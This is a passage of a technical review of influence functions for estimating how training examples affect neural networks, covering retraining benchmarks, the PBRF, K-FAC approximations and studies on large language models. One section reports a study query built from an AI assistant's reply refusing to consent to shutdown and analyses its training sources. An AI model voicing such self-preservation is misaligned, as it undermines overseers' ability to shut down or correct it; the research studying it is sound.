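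The claim in their title spread. Two years later, Bae and colleagues described the fragility of influence functions in neural networks as a common belief, which they then disputed.

### Doubts about the test itself

Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, argued that the validation procedure might be at fault. They repeated the Iris experiment 50 times for each network size and found no significant effect of depth or width on the rank correlation. They attributed their disagreement with Basu and colleagues to the lack of reported statistical tests in the earlier work.

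A difference between the replication and the original weakens this conclusion. After removing each flower, Epifano and colleagues retrained only the network's last layer and computed influence only for that layer. With the earlier layers frozen, the last layer is a logistic regression on fixed features, so its loss is convex regardless of the network's depth. Depth would probably matter less in this test than in one that retrained every parameter. Their results on MNIST and CIFAR-10 also agreed with the earlier ones. The correlation was significant only for a small fully connected network on MNIST, and it fell sharply as the number of parameters grew.

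They also criticised the use of rank correlation, which depends only on order and so misses errors in the size of the estimated changes. In their example, an Iris network and an MNIST network both scored about 0.85, although the estimated and measured changes matched closely for Iris and differed widely for MNIST. Because this flaw makes poor estimates look good, it cannot explain why the correlations for large networks were so low.

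Their evidence about retraining is more damaging to the earlier studies. They plotted the loss on the test example throughout the warm start. The loss settled smoothly for Iris but jumped sharply for MNIST, which they took as a sign that the network had left its original minimum. If so, the warm start no longer measured how the network responds near its trained parameters. One example also carries only about 1/150 of the total weight in Iris and 1/60,000 in MNIST, so such jumps can easily hide the effect of removing it.

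Epifano and colleagues could not find exactly where or why the procedure fails. They concluded that the published tests give no good evidence against influence functions, which does not mean that the estimates are accurate. K and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, had already rejected leave-one-out retraining as a gold standard because its results barely agreed between networks with different initial parameters.

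### Influence that fades

Because of the negative results, Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues asked in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (2023) whether researchers should stop using influence functions to explain and debug networks. They examined five assumptions behind the method and found ways to deal with four.

Convexity is one of the five, but Schioppa and colleagues proved that a local version of the result holds without it. If the gradient is zero at the trained parameters and the Hessian there is invertible, a slightly reweighted loss has its own point of zero gradient nearby, and the influence formula gives the direction towards it.

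The assumption that the Hessian has a usable inverse often fails because most of its eigenvalues (the curvatures along its principal directions) are close to zero. Damping adds a constant to every eigenvalue, but makes them all positive only if that constant is larger than the magnitude of the most negative one. In a ResNet trained for one study, the most negative eigenvalue was about −5, while the regularisation used in training was around 0.0001. The study therefore restricts the calculation to the directions in which the loss curves most strongly, upwards or downwards.

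Two further assumptions concern the path that training takes. The Hessian formula ignores this path, but retraining may not reach a suitable point even if one exists nearby. TracIn, a rival method, uses the path by adding up products of gradients at checkpoints saved during training. However, it treats the steps as separate contributions, even though a change at one step alters the starting point of every later step. Schioppa and colleagues derived the term that TracIn leaves out.

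They could not rescue the assumption that the final parameters change in proportion to the example's weight. Imagine two training runs that start from the same parameters and use the same batches in the same order, but one gives a certain example slightly less weight. Once that example has moved the runs apart, they compute their gradients at different points, and so take different steps even on batches where the example is absent. If the gradients at two points differ by at most A times the distance between the points, a step with learning rate η can multiply the gap by up to 1 + ηA. With ηA = 0.01, a gap could grow 2.7-fold in 100 steps and about 21,000-fold in 1,000. Schioppa and colleagues proved that after T steps

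‖θ(ε, T) − θ(0, T)‖ ≤ C · ε · S · (1 + exp(2AS))

where ε is the change in weight, S is the sum of the learning rates over all the steps, and C limits how much the reweighting changes the gradient.

This is only an upper limit. In a bowl-shaped loss, gradient steps of moderate size bring two nearby runs closer together, so the limit is far too high for the regressions considered earlier. Schioppa and colleagues tested networks by continuing to train two partly trained models with extra weight on 16 examples. The models were a ResNet for CIFAR-10 and BERT, a language model being fine-tuned to classify sentences as positive or negative. They fixed the batch order and every random choice, so only the reweighting could separate the runs. In both models, the distance between the runs' parameters grew exponentially with the summed learning rate, quickly at first and then more slowly.

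The predictions also became less accurate as training continued. For 32 training examples and 16 test examples, the researchers computed influence scores at a checkpoint, then continued training with each training example's weight slightly reduced. At each step they compared the scores with the actual changes in test loss. For BERT, the correlation was high after a few steps but soon fell to around zero. For the ResNet, it never rose much above 0.3 and declined more gradually. Training was deterministic, so random differences between runs cannot explain the loss of accuracy.

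It is less certain that exponential divergence fully explains the fading. The limit above is still proportional to ε, so after any fixed number of steps, a small enough reweighting would have a proportional effect. But removing an example is a change of fixed size, and after enough steps it may be too large for its effect to stay proportional. The scores may also have failed because they came from a single checkpoint and the parameters kept changing afterwards. In that case, a derivative that followed the later steps could have done better.

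Schioppa and colleagues concluded that researchers should stop judging influence functions by retraining from scratch and should instead report how their accuracy changes with the number of fine-tuning steps. They also found a use for influence predictions that hold for only a few steps in correcting the model's mistakes. For each mistake, they took the 50 training examples that most supported the wrong prediction, changed their labels to the correct answer for the query, and fine-tuned the model with extra weight on them for at most 50 steps. For comparison, they relabelled randomly chosen training examples that had the same label as the wrong prediction.

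With BERT, the influential examples corrected far more errors than the random ones. With the ResNet, they raised the success rate by only 2% on average and needed 6% fewer steps. Fine-tuning on the examples that most opposed the wrong prediction, without relabelling them, worked for BERT but not for the ResNet, where only 54% of those examples had the right label. The scores are therefore good at finding examples that can change BERT's predictions. The experiment does not establish that those examples caused the errors, because relabelling an example and training on it again differs from leaving it out.

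### A poor estimate or the wrong comparison

A low correlation in any of these studies could come from a poor calculation, which threatens statistical validity, or from comparing the estimate with the effect of the wrong change to training, which threatens construct validity.

Some of the bad results were certainly due to poor calculation rather than to influence functions themselves. When Schioppa and colleagues computed the inverse-Hessian product with the conjugate gradient method, which assumes that the loss curves upwards in every direction, the scores had no predictive power at any step. They obtained the results described above with a related method that does not make this assumption.

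Even when every calculation is exact, an estimate can disagree with a test because the test makes a different change from the one the estimate was designed to approximate. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* with a logistic regression on pictures of clothing. Its loss has one minimum, so they could compute the effects of different changes precisely. Removing an example and increasing its weight by a finite amount produced different rankings of the training data. The effect of taking one gradient step on an example was almost unrelated to the effect of slightly reweighting it and training to the new minimum. When they compared an estimate only with the change it was designed to approximate, the remaining disagreement grew with the size of that change. They found the same pattern in a check on a small convolutional network.

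A warm start that stops after a fixed number of steps lies between one gradient step and full retraining, so a poor match with it is hard to interpret. Basu and colleagues defended their warm starts by comparing them with cold starts. The final parameters differed little, and the influence estimates correlated about equally well with both. The two kinds of retraining could still disagree about individual examples, because two sets of measurements can correlate equally with a third without matching each other. To find the cause of a poor match, researchers would have to measure each difference between the estimate and a cold start separately, as Bae and colleagues did in 2022 when they divided the mismatch into five sources.

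## Why the estimates miss retraining: the five-part analysis of 2022

Bae and colleagues separated the five sources of mismatch by putting four intermediate calculations between a cold start and the influence estimate. The table lists them in order, and each changes one thing about the calculation before it. PBRF stands for proximal Bregman response function, a modified form of retraining that the group devised.

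| Calculation | Starting parameters | Objective | Difference from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold start | Original initial ones | Loss without the example | – |
| Warm start | Trained ones | Loss without the example | Warm-start gap |
| Proximal warm start | Trained ones | The same, plus a penalty on moving the parameters | Proximity gap |
| PBRF | Trained ones | Keep the old predictions but fit the example worse, with the same penalty | Non-convergence gap |
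| Linearised PBRF | Trained ones | A quadratic approximation of the PBRF objective | Linearisation error |
| Influence estimate | Trained ones | No training, only an approximate solution of linear equations | Solver error |

The three gaps threaten construct validity because neighbouring rows have different correct answers, so the gaps would remain even with exact arithmetic. The two errors only make the answer less exact, which threatens statistical validity.

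### Where retraining starts

When a loss has many minima, the one gradient descent reaches depends on where it starts. Suppose a model has two parameters, a and b, both initially zero. It fits one training example perfectly when a + b = 2 and another when b = 2. Training on both examples leads to a = 0 and b = 2.

Without the second example, any a and b that add up to 2 minimise the loss. A warm start begins at such a pair, so the parameters do not move. A cold start from zero raises a and b equally and stops at a = 1 and b = 1. If the model's prediction for the query is b, removing the example changes that prediction from 2 to 1 under a cold start and leaves it at 2 under a warm start. This difference, called the warm-start gap, vanishes when the loss has a single minimum, as in penalised logistic regression.

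The influence estimate here matches the warm-start result. The trained model fits the second training example perfectly, so the example's gradient is zero, which makes its estimated influence zero. A memorised example can therefore seem to have no influence, even though a network trained without it would give a different answer.

### Damping and the Gauss-Newton Hessian

Besides the flat directions that make the Hessian non-invertible, a network's loss may have directions in which it curves downwards. In those directions, the influence formula gives a step towards a maximum instead of a minimum. Researchers usually modify the Hessian in two steps to fix these problems.

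They first replace the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton Hessian:

G = (1/N) · Σᵢ Jᵢᵀ Hᵢ Jᵢ

Jᵢ contains the rates at which the network's outputs on example i change with each parameter. Hᵢ contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to those outputs. G keeps the curvature of the loss but leaves out the curvature of the network. Squared error and cross-entropy (the usual loss for classification) never curve downwards as functions of the output, so G has no negative curvature.

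For a one-parameter network that predicts θ², with a target of 1 and half the squared error as the loss, the Hessian is 4θ² + 2(θ² − 1) and G is 4θ². At θ = 0.5, the Hessian is −0.5 and G is 1. At θ = 1, where the prediction is correct, both equal 4. G omits the term 2(θ² − 1), which is proportional to the model's error, so the two agree closely when the model fits its training data well.

G can still be zero in some directions, so the second step is to add damping of strength λ to the diagonal. Damping may look like a numerical convenience, but it changes the treatment. To see why, add the penalty (λ/2)‖θ − θ(0)‖² to the training objective, where θ(0) is the trained parameters. Both the penalty and its slope are zero at θ(0), so the trained parameters are still the minimum. The penalty's second derivative is λ in every direction. Repeating the derivation of the influence function with this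 penalty gives

(H + λI) · θ′(0) = ∇L(z, θ(0))

where I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. This is the damped formula. A damped estimate is therefore the slope for a kind of retraining that penalises distance from the trained parameters, and the proximity gap is the difference that this penalty makes.

Damping multiplies the estimated shift in a direction with curvature c by c/(c + λ). With λ = 0.001, the value in most of Bae and colleagues' experiments, the shift shrinks by 0.1% where the curvature is 1, by half where it is 0.001, and by 99% where it is 0.00001. Since most curvatures in a trained network are close to zero, damping almost eliminates the estimated shift in most directions. Stopping a warm start early has a similar effect when the loss is quadratic, because gradient descent moves slowly where the loss is nearly flat, so a damped estimate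 resembles a brief warm start more than a complete one.

### When training has stopped early

The earlier model, which predicts one value for the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 and 30, would reach their mean of 10 if fully trained. If its developer stopped training at 7, a warm start without the 30 would end at 5, a change of −2. Continuing with all five numbers would end at 10, a change of +3. Removing the 30 therefore makes a difference of −5, which the warm start understates because its change combines the effects of the removal and the extra training.

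Bae and colleagues regard the effect of extra training as a nuisance. To get rid of it, they replaced the training loss with a similar objective that is already at its minimum wherever training happened to stop. The PBRF is the value of θ that minimises

(1/N) · Σᵢ D(f(θ, xᵢ), f(θˢ, xᵢ)) − ε · L(z, θ) + (λ/2) · ‖θ − θˢ‖²

Here θˢ denotes the parameters at which training stopped, f(θ, xᵢ) is the network's output for training input xᵢ, and setting ε = 1/N corresponds to removing example z.

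The first term penalises changes to the model's predictions on the training data. D is the Bregman divergence, the amount by which the loss at the new output y exceeds the tangent line drawn at the old output yˢ:

D(y, yˢ) = L(y, t) − L(yˢ, t) − ∇L(yˢ, t)ᵀ(y − yˢ)

If the loss is half the squared error, D is half the squared distance between the two outputs, and the true target t cancels out. With cross-entropy, the first term has the same effect as training the network on its own earlier predictions instead of the labels.

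The second term lowers the objective when the loss on example z rises, so it pushes the model to fit that example worse. The third is the proximity penalty from damping. A review of interpretability research, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), notes that the first and third terms are never negative and are both zero at θˢ. The trained parameters therefore minimise the objective when ε = 0, no matter how early training stopped, and the derivation of the influence function can start from that minimum.

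For the model stopped at 7, with no damping, the objective is ½(θ − 7)² − (1/5) · ½(θ − 30)². Its minimum is at 1.25, a shift of −5.75. This is much closer to the true effect of −5 than the warm start's −2. The shift is slightly too large in magnitude because the model fits the 30 worse at 7 than it would at 10.

### The remaining errors

The influence estimate for the same model is (7 − 30)/5 = −4.6, compared with the PBRF's −5.75. The difference is linearisation error, which comes from following the tangent line instead of the curve. In a network, the outputs are also nonlinear in the parameters, which adds to this error. *Steering by Influence* (2026) describes the damped Gauss-Newton estimate as the exact influence for the PBRF, which is true of the slope at ε = 0 but not of a finite step such as removing an example.

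Solver error comes from approximating the inverse of the matrix. Bae and colleagues used LiSSA, the iterative method that Koh and Liang had used, which adds up a long series. For a single number a between 0 and 1, the series is

1/a = 1 + (1 − a) + (1 − a)² + …

A hundred terms of the series give 1/0.5 almost exactly, but for 1/0.01 they give only 63 instead of 100. Damping of about 0.006 would have given the same result. Stopping the series early therefore acts as hidden damping, most strongly in flat directions. Because a solver that stops too soon also changes which treatment the estimate describes, the boundary between gaps and errors is less sharp than their names make it seem.

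### What Bae and colleagues measured

For each model, they trained a base network on all the data, then repeated the procedure 20 times, deleting a different randomly chosen training example each time. The cold starts began from the base network's initial parameters, used the same batch order as far as possible, and ran for one and a half times the original number of epochs (passes through the training data). The warm starts and the PBRF began from the trained parameters and ran for half the original number.

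The models ranged from logistic regression to a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models. They also included multilayer perceptrons (plain fully connected networks), four convolutional networks, and an autoencoder, which compresses images and reconstructs them. Bae and colleagues measured each gap or error as the average distance between the two versions' outputs on the training data. The table gives some of the results. Fashion-MNIST contains small pictures of clothing, and Penn Treebank is a collection of English text.

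| Model and data | Warm-start gap | Proximity gap | Non-convergence gap | Linearisation error | Solver error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, cancer data | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Multilayer perceptron, Fashion-MNIST | 2.968 | 0.385 | 0.408 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| ResNet-20, MNIST | 4.433 | 4.061 | 4.940 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Autoencoder, MNIST | 20.743 | 14.330 | 11.409 | 0.000 | 0.307 |
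| Transformer, Penn Treebank | 57.926 | 30.756 | 61.675 | 5.002 | 3.316 |

Outputs have different scales in different models, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. In nearly all the networks, the three gaps are far larger than the two errors. The errors are most noticeable in the transformer, which is also where the non-convergence gap is largest. Bae and colleagues stopped training it after ten epochs because it was beginning to overfit.

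These distances do not show how much each gap distorts a ranking of training examples. A large shift common to all examples, such as one from extra training, hardly affects the ranking, while a much smaller error that varies between examples could distort it more. Correlations are more informative, and Bae and colleagues calculated them for the change in loss on randomly selected test images, using a tenth of MNIST. Each cell gives the Pearson correlation with the influence estimates, then the Spearman rank correlation.

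| Compared with | Multilayer perceptron | LeNet | AlexNet | VGG13 | ResNet-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold start | −0.55 / 0.01 | −0.19 / 0.12 | −0.16 / −0.08 | 0.45 / −0.07 | 0.09 / −0.06 |
| Warm start | 0.22 / 0.35 | 0.32 / 0.25 | 0.51 / 0.58 | −0.28 / −0.51 | 0.02 / 0.09 |
| PBRF | 0.98 / 0.99 | 0.93 / 0.52 | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.98 / 0.77 | 0.81 / 0.76 |

The estimates correlate closely with the PBRF, weakly and irregularly with warm starts, and not consistently with cold starts. The individual correlations for retraining are unstable. If each comes from 20 deletions, values between about −0.44 and 0.44 are indistinguishable from zero. The paper reports −0.55 for the multilayer perceptron, but one of its appendices gives −0.10 for what appears to be the same comparison. It is therefore safer to conclude that the estimates did not predict the cold starts at all than that they tended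 to predict the opposite of what happened.

For LeNet, the influence estimates agree less well even with the PBRF. The Pearson correlation is 0.93 but the rank correlation is only 0.52, which usually means that a few examples with large effects lie close to the line while the rest are poorly ordered. Such estimates could still identify the most influential images.

The Gauss-Newton matrix does not explain the pattern. When Bae and colleagues repeated the tests on multilayer perceptrons with the ordinary Hessian, the Pearson correlations with the PBRF were between 0.85 and 0.98 on four data sets, and the correlations with cold-start retraining were all slightly below zero.

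They also varied the settings of a multilayer perceptron on MNIST:

- Wider networks had smaller linearisation errors, in keeping with earlier findings that very wide networks behave almost linearly during training. Depth made no clear difference, although Basu and colleagues had found that it lowered accuracy.
- Stronger weight decay reduced all the gaps and errors, probably because it makes the loss more bowl-shaped.
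- Stronger damping reduced the linearisation and solver errors but widened the proximity gap. The estimate thus became a more accurate answer to a question further from the original one.
- Removing a larger share of the data sharply increased the linearisation error and also widened the warm-start gap.

Damping shows why a smaller error is not always an improvement. With very large λ, the PBRF would hardly move from the trained parameters, and an influence estimate could match it almost perfectly yet be of little use for predicting the result of retraining.

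### The charge of circularity

Bae and colleagues concluded that influence functions give "accurate answers to a different question". An obvious objection is that they chose the question after seeing the answers. They constructed the PBRF so that its slope would equal the damped influence estimate, and then found that the two agree. One could defend almost any inaccurate estimator in the same way, by working out what it does approximate and calling that the goal. Schioppa and colleagues' recommendation to evaluate influence methods on "what they can potentially do" is open to the same objection.

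The agreement is still partly an empirical result. The construction guarantees the slope at ε = 0, but a network's response to a full removal could have departed from that slope, and the results for LeNet and ResNet-20 are far from perfect. The high correlations are evidence that the estimates are statistically valid for the PBRF, but they do not establish construct validity, which depends on whether the PBRF is what a researcher wanted to know.

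A fixed target also helps researchers improve the calculations. Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Groups Don't Move as One*, used the PBRF to evaluate a new estimator for removing groups of examples. The estimator predicted the PBRF's effects on test losses better than the sum of individual estimates did. Grosse and colleagues adopted the PBRF as the target for large language models. But a method that approximates the PBRF better may not approximate retraining better, especially where the gaps between the two are large.

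The case for accepting the new target is strongest for the non-convergence gap. If training stopped early, comparing a warm start with the original model mixes the effect of removing the example with the effect of training longer, so the flaw is in the benchmark rather than the estimate. Bae and colleagues tested this by continuing training twice, once with the example and once without it, and taking the difference. On the same four data sets, the Pearson correlation with influence estimates rose from 0.05–0.44 for ordinary warm starts to 0.52–0.92. Because this comparison actually removes the example and does not use the PBRF, it is the paper's best answer to the charge of circularity.

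The cold starts had a similar problem, since they trained for 50% longer than the base network. A fairer test would compare them with networks trained just as long on all the data. Some of the mismatch between the estimates and the cold starts may also come from the benchmark.

The proximity gap depends on λ, which the researcher chooses. The warm-start gap is harder to dismiss, because asking what a model would have been like without an example means asking about a cold start. A comment on the LessWrong forum post *if influence functions are not approximating leave one out* points out that learning an example and later unlearning it is not equivalent to never having learned it. In the two-parameter model, the version that unlearned the example predicts 2 for the query, while the version that never saw it predicts 1.

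Bae and colleagues argue that the tasks people use influence functions for typically do not require exact retraining. To test this, they gave random labels to a tenth of the training images in a digit dataset, then ranked every image by its self-influence, the estimated effect of removing it on the model's loss on that same image. The top 20% of the ranking contained more than 80% of the mislabelled images, whether the scores came from the PBRF or from influence estimates.

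The reply works for this kind of debugging because the scores only determine which images a person looks at first. Whether a label is wrong doesn't depend on the effect of retraining, so an error in the ranking only adds a little inspection. The same applies to a search for influential examples if the developer then examines or tests the ones it finds. The experiment is limited, though, because it compared the ranking only with inspection in random order, and a developer could also start with the images on which the model has the highest loss.

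The right target is less settled when the goal is to explain one particular trained model. *Prototype Language Models* (2026) argues that retraining results are an important target for such explanations but not the only ground truth. A developer who wants to know which training examples a finished network's prediction is most sensitive to could reasonably prefer the PBRF, as long as they don't claim that those examples were necessary for the prediction.

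The reply does not cover claims about what a model would have been without the data. *GUDA* (2026), for example, studies how an image generator would behave if a whole group of training images, such as those in one artistic style, had been absent. Someone who wants to know whether a generator could imitate a painter without having seen the painter's work needs to know what a different training run would have produced, as does a researcher who claims that a language model acquired a behaviour from certain documents. The PBRF describes a change to a model that has already learned from the data. Bae returned to retraining in a later paper, *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024), which tests attribution methods by removing the examples they rank highest, retraining with three random seeds, and checking whether the model now misclassifies the query.

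Under this analysis, the proxy treatment differs from removal mainly because it starts from a finished model and keeps that model's predictions and parameters close to their old values. The reduced weight that König and colleagues point to matters less.

Later results suggest that the estimates are more closely related to retraining than the 2022 correlations imply. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, improved the solver and compared the estimates with networks retrained on different subsets of the data. The rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs was around 0.5 in many settings, and often rose to 0.6 when they averaged the estimates over several trained networks. For a convolutional network, the averaged estimates reached 0.6, compared with 0.25 for a coarser approximation of the inverse Hessian.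 Good estimates required the flat directions, which a truncated solver neglects.

Solver error therefore matters more than its small size in 2022 suggested. It may have been small then partly because Bae and colleagues ran LiSSA for up to 10,000 steps and averaged five runs, which is practical for small networks but not for the largest ones. The test also differed in removing many examples at once, which changes a model more than removing one and makes the effect easier to distinguish from the randomness of training. Even at 0.6, the estimates would put many subsets in the wrong order, but they clearly contain some information about what retraining would do.

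## A 52-billion-parameter language model: influence estimates without retraining

The only language model in Bae and colleagues' analysis was a small transformer. A year later, Grosse and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic and the University of Toronto, computed influence estimates for four transformer language models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. Until then, no one had applied influence functions to a model with more than 300 million parameters.

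Each query consisted of a prompt and a completion, and the outcome was the completion's log-probability. A positive score means that adding a training passage would make the completion more likely. The target was the PBRF rather than retraining, so computing the scores required the inverse of the damped Gauss-Newton Hessian. For 52 billion parameters, that matrix would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, far too many to store, and the iterative solver from the earlier studies needs a new run of perhaps thousands of steps for every query.

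### Replacing one huge matrix with many small ones

The solution was Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC), which James Martens and Roger Grosse introduced in 2015 to speed up training. K-FAC simplifies the Gauss-Newton Hessian in two steps.

The first step keeps one block of the matrix for each layer and sets all other entries to zero. This assumes that weight changes in different layers do not interact.

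The second step simplifies each block. The gradient for the weight between input j and output i of a layer is aⱼsᵢ, where aⱼ is the activation arriving at the input and sᵢ is the slope of the loss with respect to the output. The entries of the block are averages of products of such gradients. K-FAC assumes that activations and slopes are statistically independent, so that an average of products becomes a product of averages:

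G ≈ A ⊗ S, where A = E[aaᵀ] and S = E[ssᵀ]

The symbol ⊗ is the Kronecker product, which replaces each entry of A with that entry times S. The inverse of A ⊗ S is A⁻¹ ⊗ S⁻¹, so only the two small matrices need inverting. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, the full block has 16 trillion entries, while A and S together have 17 million.

Consider a layer with two inputs and two outputs that processes two kinds of token (a word or piece of a word) equally often. The first kind has activations a = (2, 0) and slopes s = (1, 0). The second has a = (0, 1) and s = (0, 2). Writing diag for a matrix with the listed numbers on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the averages are

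A = diag(2, 0.5), S = diag(0.5, 2), A ⊗ S = diag(1, 4, 0.25, 1)

| Weight | True curvature | K-FAC | EK-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 to output 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Input 1 to output 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Input 2 to output 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Input 2 to output 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

K-FAC assigns the highest curvature to a weight that has none, because it assumes that a large activation at input 1 sometimes coincides with a large slope at output 2, which never happens here. It also halves the curvature of the two weights that matter. The influence formula divides by curvature, so without damping the estimated shifts of those two weights would be double the correct size.

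The eigenvalue-corrected version, EK-FAC, keeps the directions that K-FAC finds, which in this example are the individual weights, but measures the average squared gradient along each one. This restores the true values in the table but cannot correct the directions. Suppose every training passage contained one token of each kind, and their gradients always added up to (2, 0, 0, 2). The curvature would then be 8 when the first and last weights move together and 0 when they move in opposite directions, but EK-FAC would give 4 for both. This problem affects language models because tokens in real text depend on one another. Grosse and colleagues estimated A and S as if tokens were independent and used the gradient of the whole passage only for the eigenvalue correction.

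### Further shortcuts

A transformer alternates attention layers, which carry information between positions in the text, with multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process each position separately. Grosse and colleagues included only the MLP weights, which make up most of the parameters, and held the rest fixed. Unlike the approximations to the Hessian, this restriction changes the treatment. The estimate is now for a document that can change the MLP layers but not the attention layers, which raises a question of construct validity that a better solver would not settle.

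To save memory in the largest model, they also split A and S into two blocks each and ignored the interactions between blocks. When they tried this on the 810-million-parameter model, it slightly lowered the agreement with full EK-FAC. They set the damping in each layer to a tenth of the layer's average curvature. By the damping formula, a direction with a hundredth of the average curvature keeps only 9% of its estimated shift.

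Even when the inverse takes little compute, scoring a document requires its gradient, and computing gradients for the whole training corpus takes about as much compute as pre-training the model. The researchers' first remedy was to compute influence only for the 10,000 passages that scored highest on a variant of BM25, a standard keyword-search formula. BM25 scores a document by the words it shares with the query and gives rare words more weight. In a collection of ten million documents, a word found in 100 of them counts about 17 times as much as a word found in half of them.

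Preselection picks documents that share words with the query, so it misses any influence that works through meaning alone. For most experiments, the researchers therefore used a second method, query batching. They compressed the gradients of many queries to fit them in memory, then computed each document's gradient once and compared it with every query. The compression caused negligible error. For most of the later experiments, they scanned at least ten million passages. This was still a fraction of the corpus, and they acknowledge that they probably missed passages with more influence than those they found.

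### How they checked the estimates

Grosse and colleagues compared their estimates with the PBRF because retraining a language model with passages removed would have taken far too much compute. They first tested small regression and image networks, using 500 random training examples for each of ten test examples, and then the 810-million-parameter language model, using five queries. For that model, they could only approximate the PBRF, which they did by running many optimisation steps.

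EK-FAC matched the PBRF about as well as the iterative solver LiSSA did and was orders of magnitude faster over several queries. Both did better than gradient similarity, which multiplies the query's gradient by the document's and leaves out the Hessian. *Under the Influence* (2026) derives gradient similarity from TracIn by keeping only the final checkpoint. For a query about how economists measure inflation, 36 of EK-FAC's top 50 passages contained relevant keywords, compared with 10 for gradient similarity, which ranked a page about damaged cars first.

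The comparison with the PBRF supports the calculation, at least for models with up to 810 million parameters. It does not show how closely the PBRF resembles retraining, which Grosse and colleagues explicitly set aside. The keyword count is weaker evidence, because a passage can be relevant to a query without having affected the model's answer.

### Abstraction, sparsity and word order

One query used an AI assistant's reply refusing to consent to being shut down. For the 810-million-parameter model, the 20 most influential passages shared short strings of words with the reply but had little to do with its meaning. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top passage was a science-fiction scene in which the computer Hal asks why its crew must leave, and the second described a man close to death in a desert. Queries about arithmetic and programming showed a similar change. In the smallest model,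 English passages that influenced an English query had almost no influence on its Korean and Turkish translations, but their influence on the translations grew with model size.

Inferring this trend assumes that the estimates are equally good at every model size, but Grosse and colleagues checked them only at the smallest size. They also usually left out passages whose influence was concentrated in a few tokens, because these often looked irrelevant. They could not tell whether such passages reflected errors in the algorithm or real influence. Leaving them out makes the lists look more sensible than unfiltered lists would.

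Influence was uneven but not concentrated in a few documents. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of passages accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. For eight queries on the largest model, no passage scored above 1, the level at which one extra copy would multiply the probability of the completion by about 2.7. Grosse and colleagues concluded that the model had learned these responses from many examples.

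Low scores alone do not rule out memorisation. In a check on six famous passages that the model could recite, the top results always contained the exact text. The best match for three sentences from the Gettysburg Address scored 0.452, but the best match for the opening line of *Anna Karenina* scored only 0.009, probably because the corpus contains so many copies of the line that adding or removing one hardly matters. A keyword search gives better evidence against copying in the assistant's ordinary replies, because it should easily find copied text and it found no near-identical passages.

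The most surprising result was that influence depended heavily on word order. Grosse and colleagues invented the fact that the first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff, and measured how much various training sentences would help the model complete it. Sentences that gave the office first and the name second had high influence, even when reworded. Sentences that began with the name had much less, and deleting the office from them made no difference, so their remaining influence came from the name alone. Translation showed the same asymmetry. For a query that put English before Mandarin, the paper reports that reversing the order in the top training passages reduced their influence by at least a factor of ten, but in its printed example the score falls only from 0.116 to 0.030.

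They suggest that because a transformer uses its lower layers to represent words it has already read and its upper layers to form predictions, a training update that helps it predict "Zorald Pfaff" may not change how it reads the name. But they stress that the experiment measures only influence estimates, which describe small changes around the final parameters. A model could still learn to reverse facts through larger changes during training.

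### Inferring the cause of an output

The same limit applies to their explanation of the shutdown reply. Most of the influential passages for the largest model were science fiction about lifelike machines, and none involved complex planning. They took this as support for the view that the model was imitating, and as weak evidence that it was not planning to preserve itself. They added that an ability to plan might have come from so many examples that none stood out.

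The Gauss-Newton Hessian treats the network's outputs as linear in its parameters, and EK-FAC leaves out interactions between layers. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that influence estimates made this way cannot represent learning that requires several layers to change together, as when a model forms a new internal circuit. If planning depends on such a circuit, the scores would be a poor way to find the documents that produced it.

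The outcome is also a substitute. The reply came from a fine-tuned assistant based on a larger model than any of the four, while the scores concern the likelihood of the same words under a smaller, pre-trained model. They can suggest which passages made a model able to produce the reply before fine-tuning, but not why the assistant gave that reply rather than another. A high score is a good reason to test whether a passage contributed to that ability, but it does not show that the reply would have been different without the passage.

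### Procedures and answers

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used EK-FAC to ask whether language models solve simple mathematics problems by retrieving answers they have seen. They studied Cohere models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. For each model, they ranked five million pre-training documents by their influence on the answers to 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions.

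The top 500 documents contained the answers to 55% of the factual questions for the 7-billion-parameter model and 30% for the larger model, which had more obscure questions. Answers to reasoning questions appeared in the top 500 only twice for the smaller model and never for the larger one, although the researchers found many intermediate answers elsewhere in the sample. The influential documents for reasoning questions often showed a method instead. For questions about the slope of a line, code or formulas for calculating slopes appeared in the top 100 documents for 16 of 20 questions with the smaller model and all 20 with the larger.

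A document's influence on one reasoning question also tended to predict its influence on another question of the same type with different numbers. Similar wording could have caused this, so Ruis and colleagues repeated the analysis with questions that looked alike but required no reasoning. The correlation mostly disappeared, although they found the formatting of the reasoning steps explained some of the original correlation. They concluded that the models had learned procedures they could apply to new numbers.

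The evidence that procedures influence reasoning is stronger than the evidence that answers do not. A corpus probably states that 7 − 4 = 3 many times, and a model that already predicts such statements well has small gradients on each of them. Every copy could then have a low score even if the copies together had taught the model the answer. It is also possible, though Ruis and colleagues consider it unlikely, that the documents most important for reasoning were rare and the small sample missed them.

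They made assumptions beyond those of Grosse and colleagues. They took the query gradients from fine-tuned models but the document gradients and the Hessian from the models before fine-tuning, which ignores the curvature of the fine-tuning stage. They also split the larger model's EK-FAC matrices into four blocks. On GPT-2 (124 million parameters), scores computed with four blocks and compressed query gradients correlated at 0.93 with the uncompressed EK-FAC scores.

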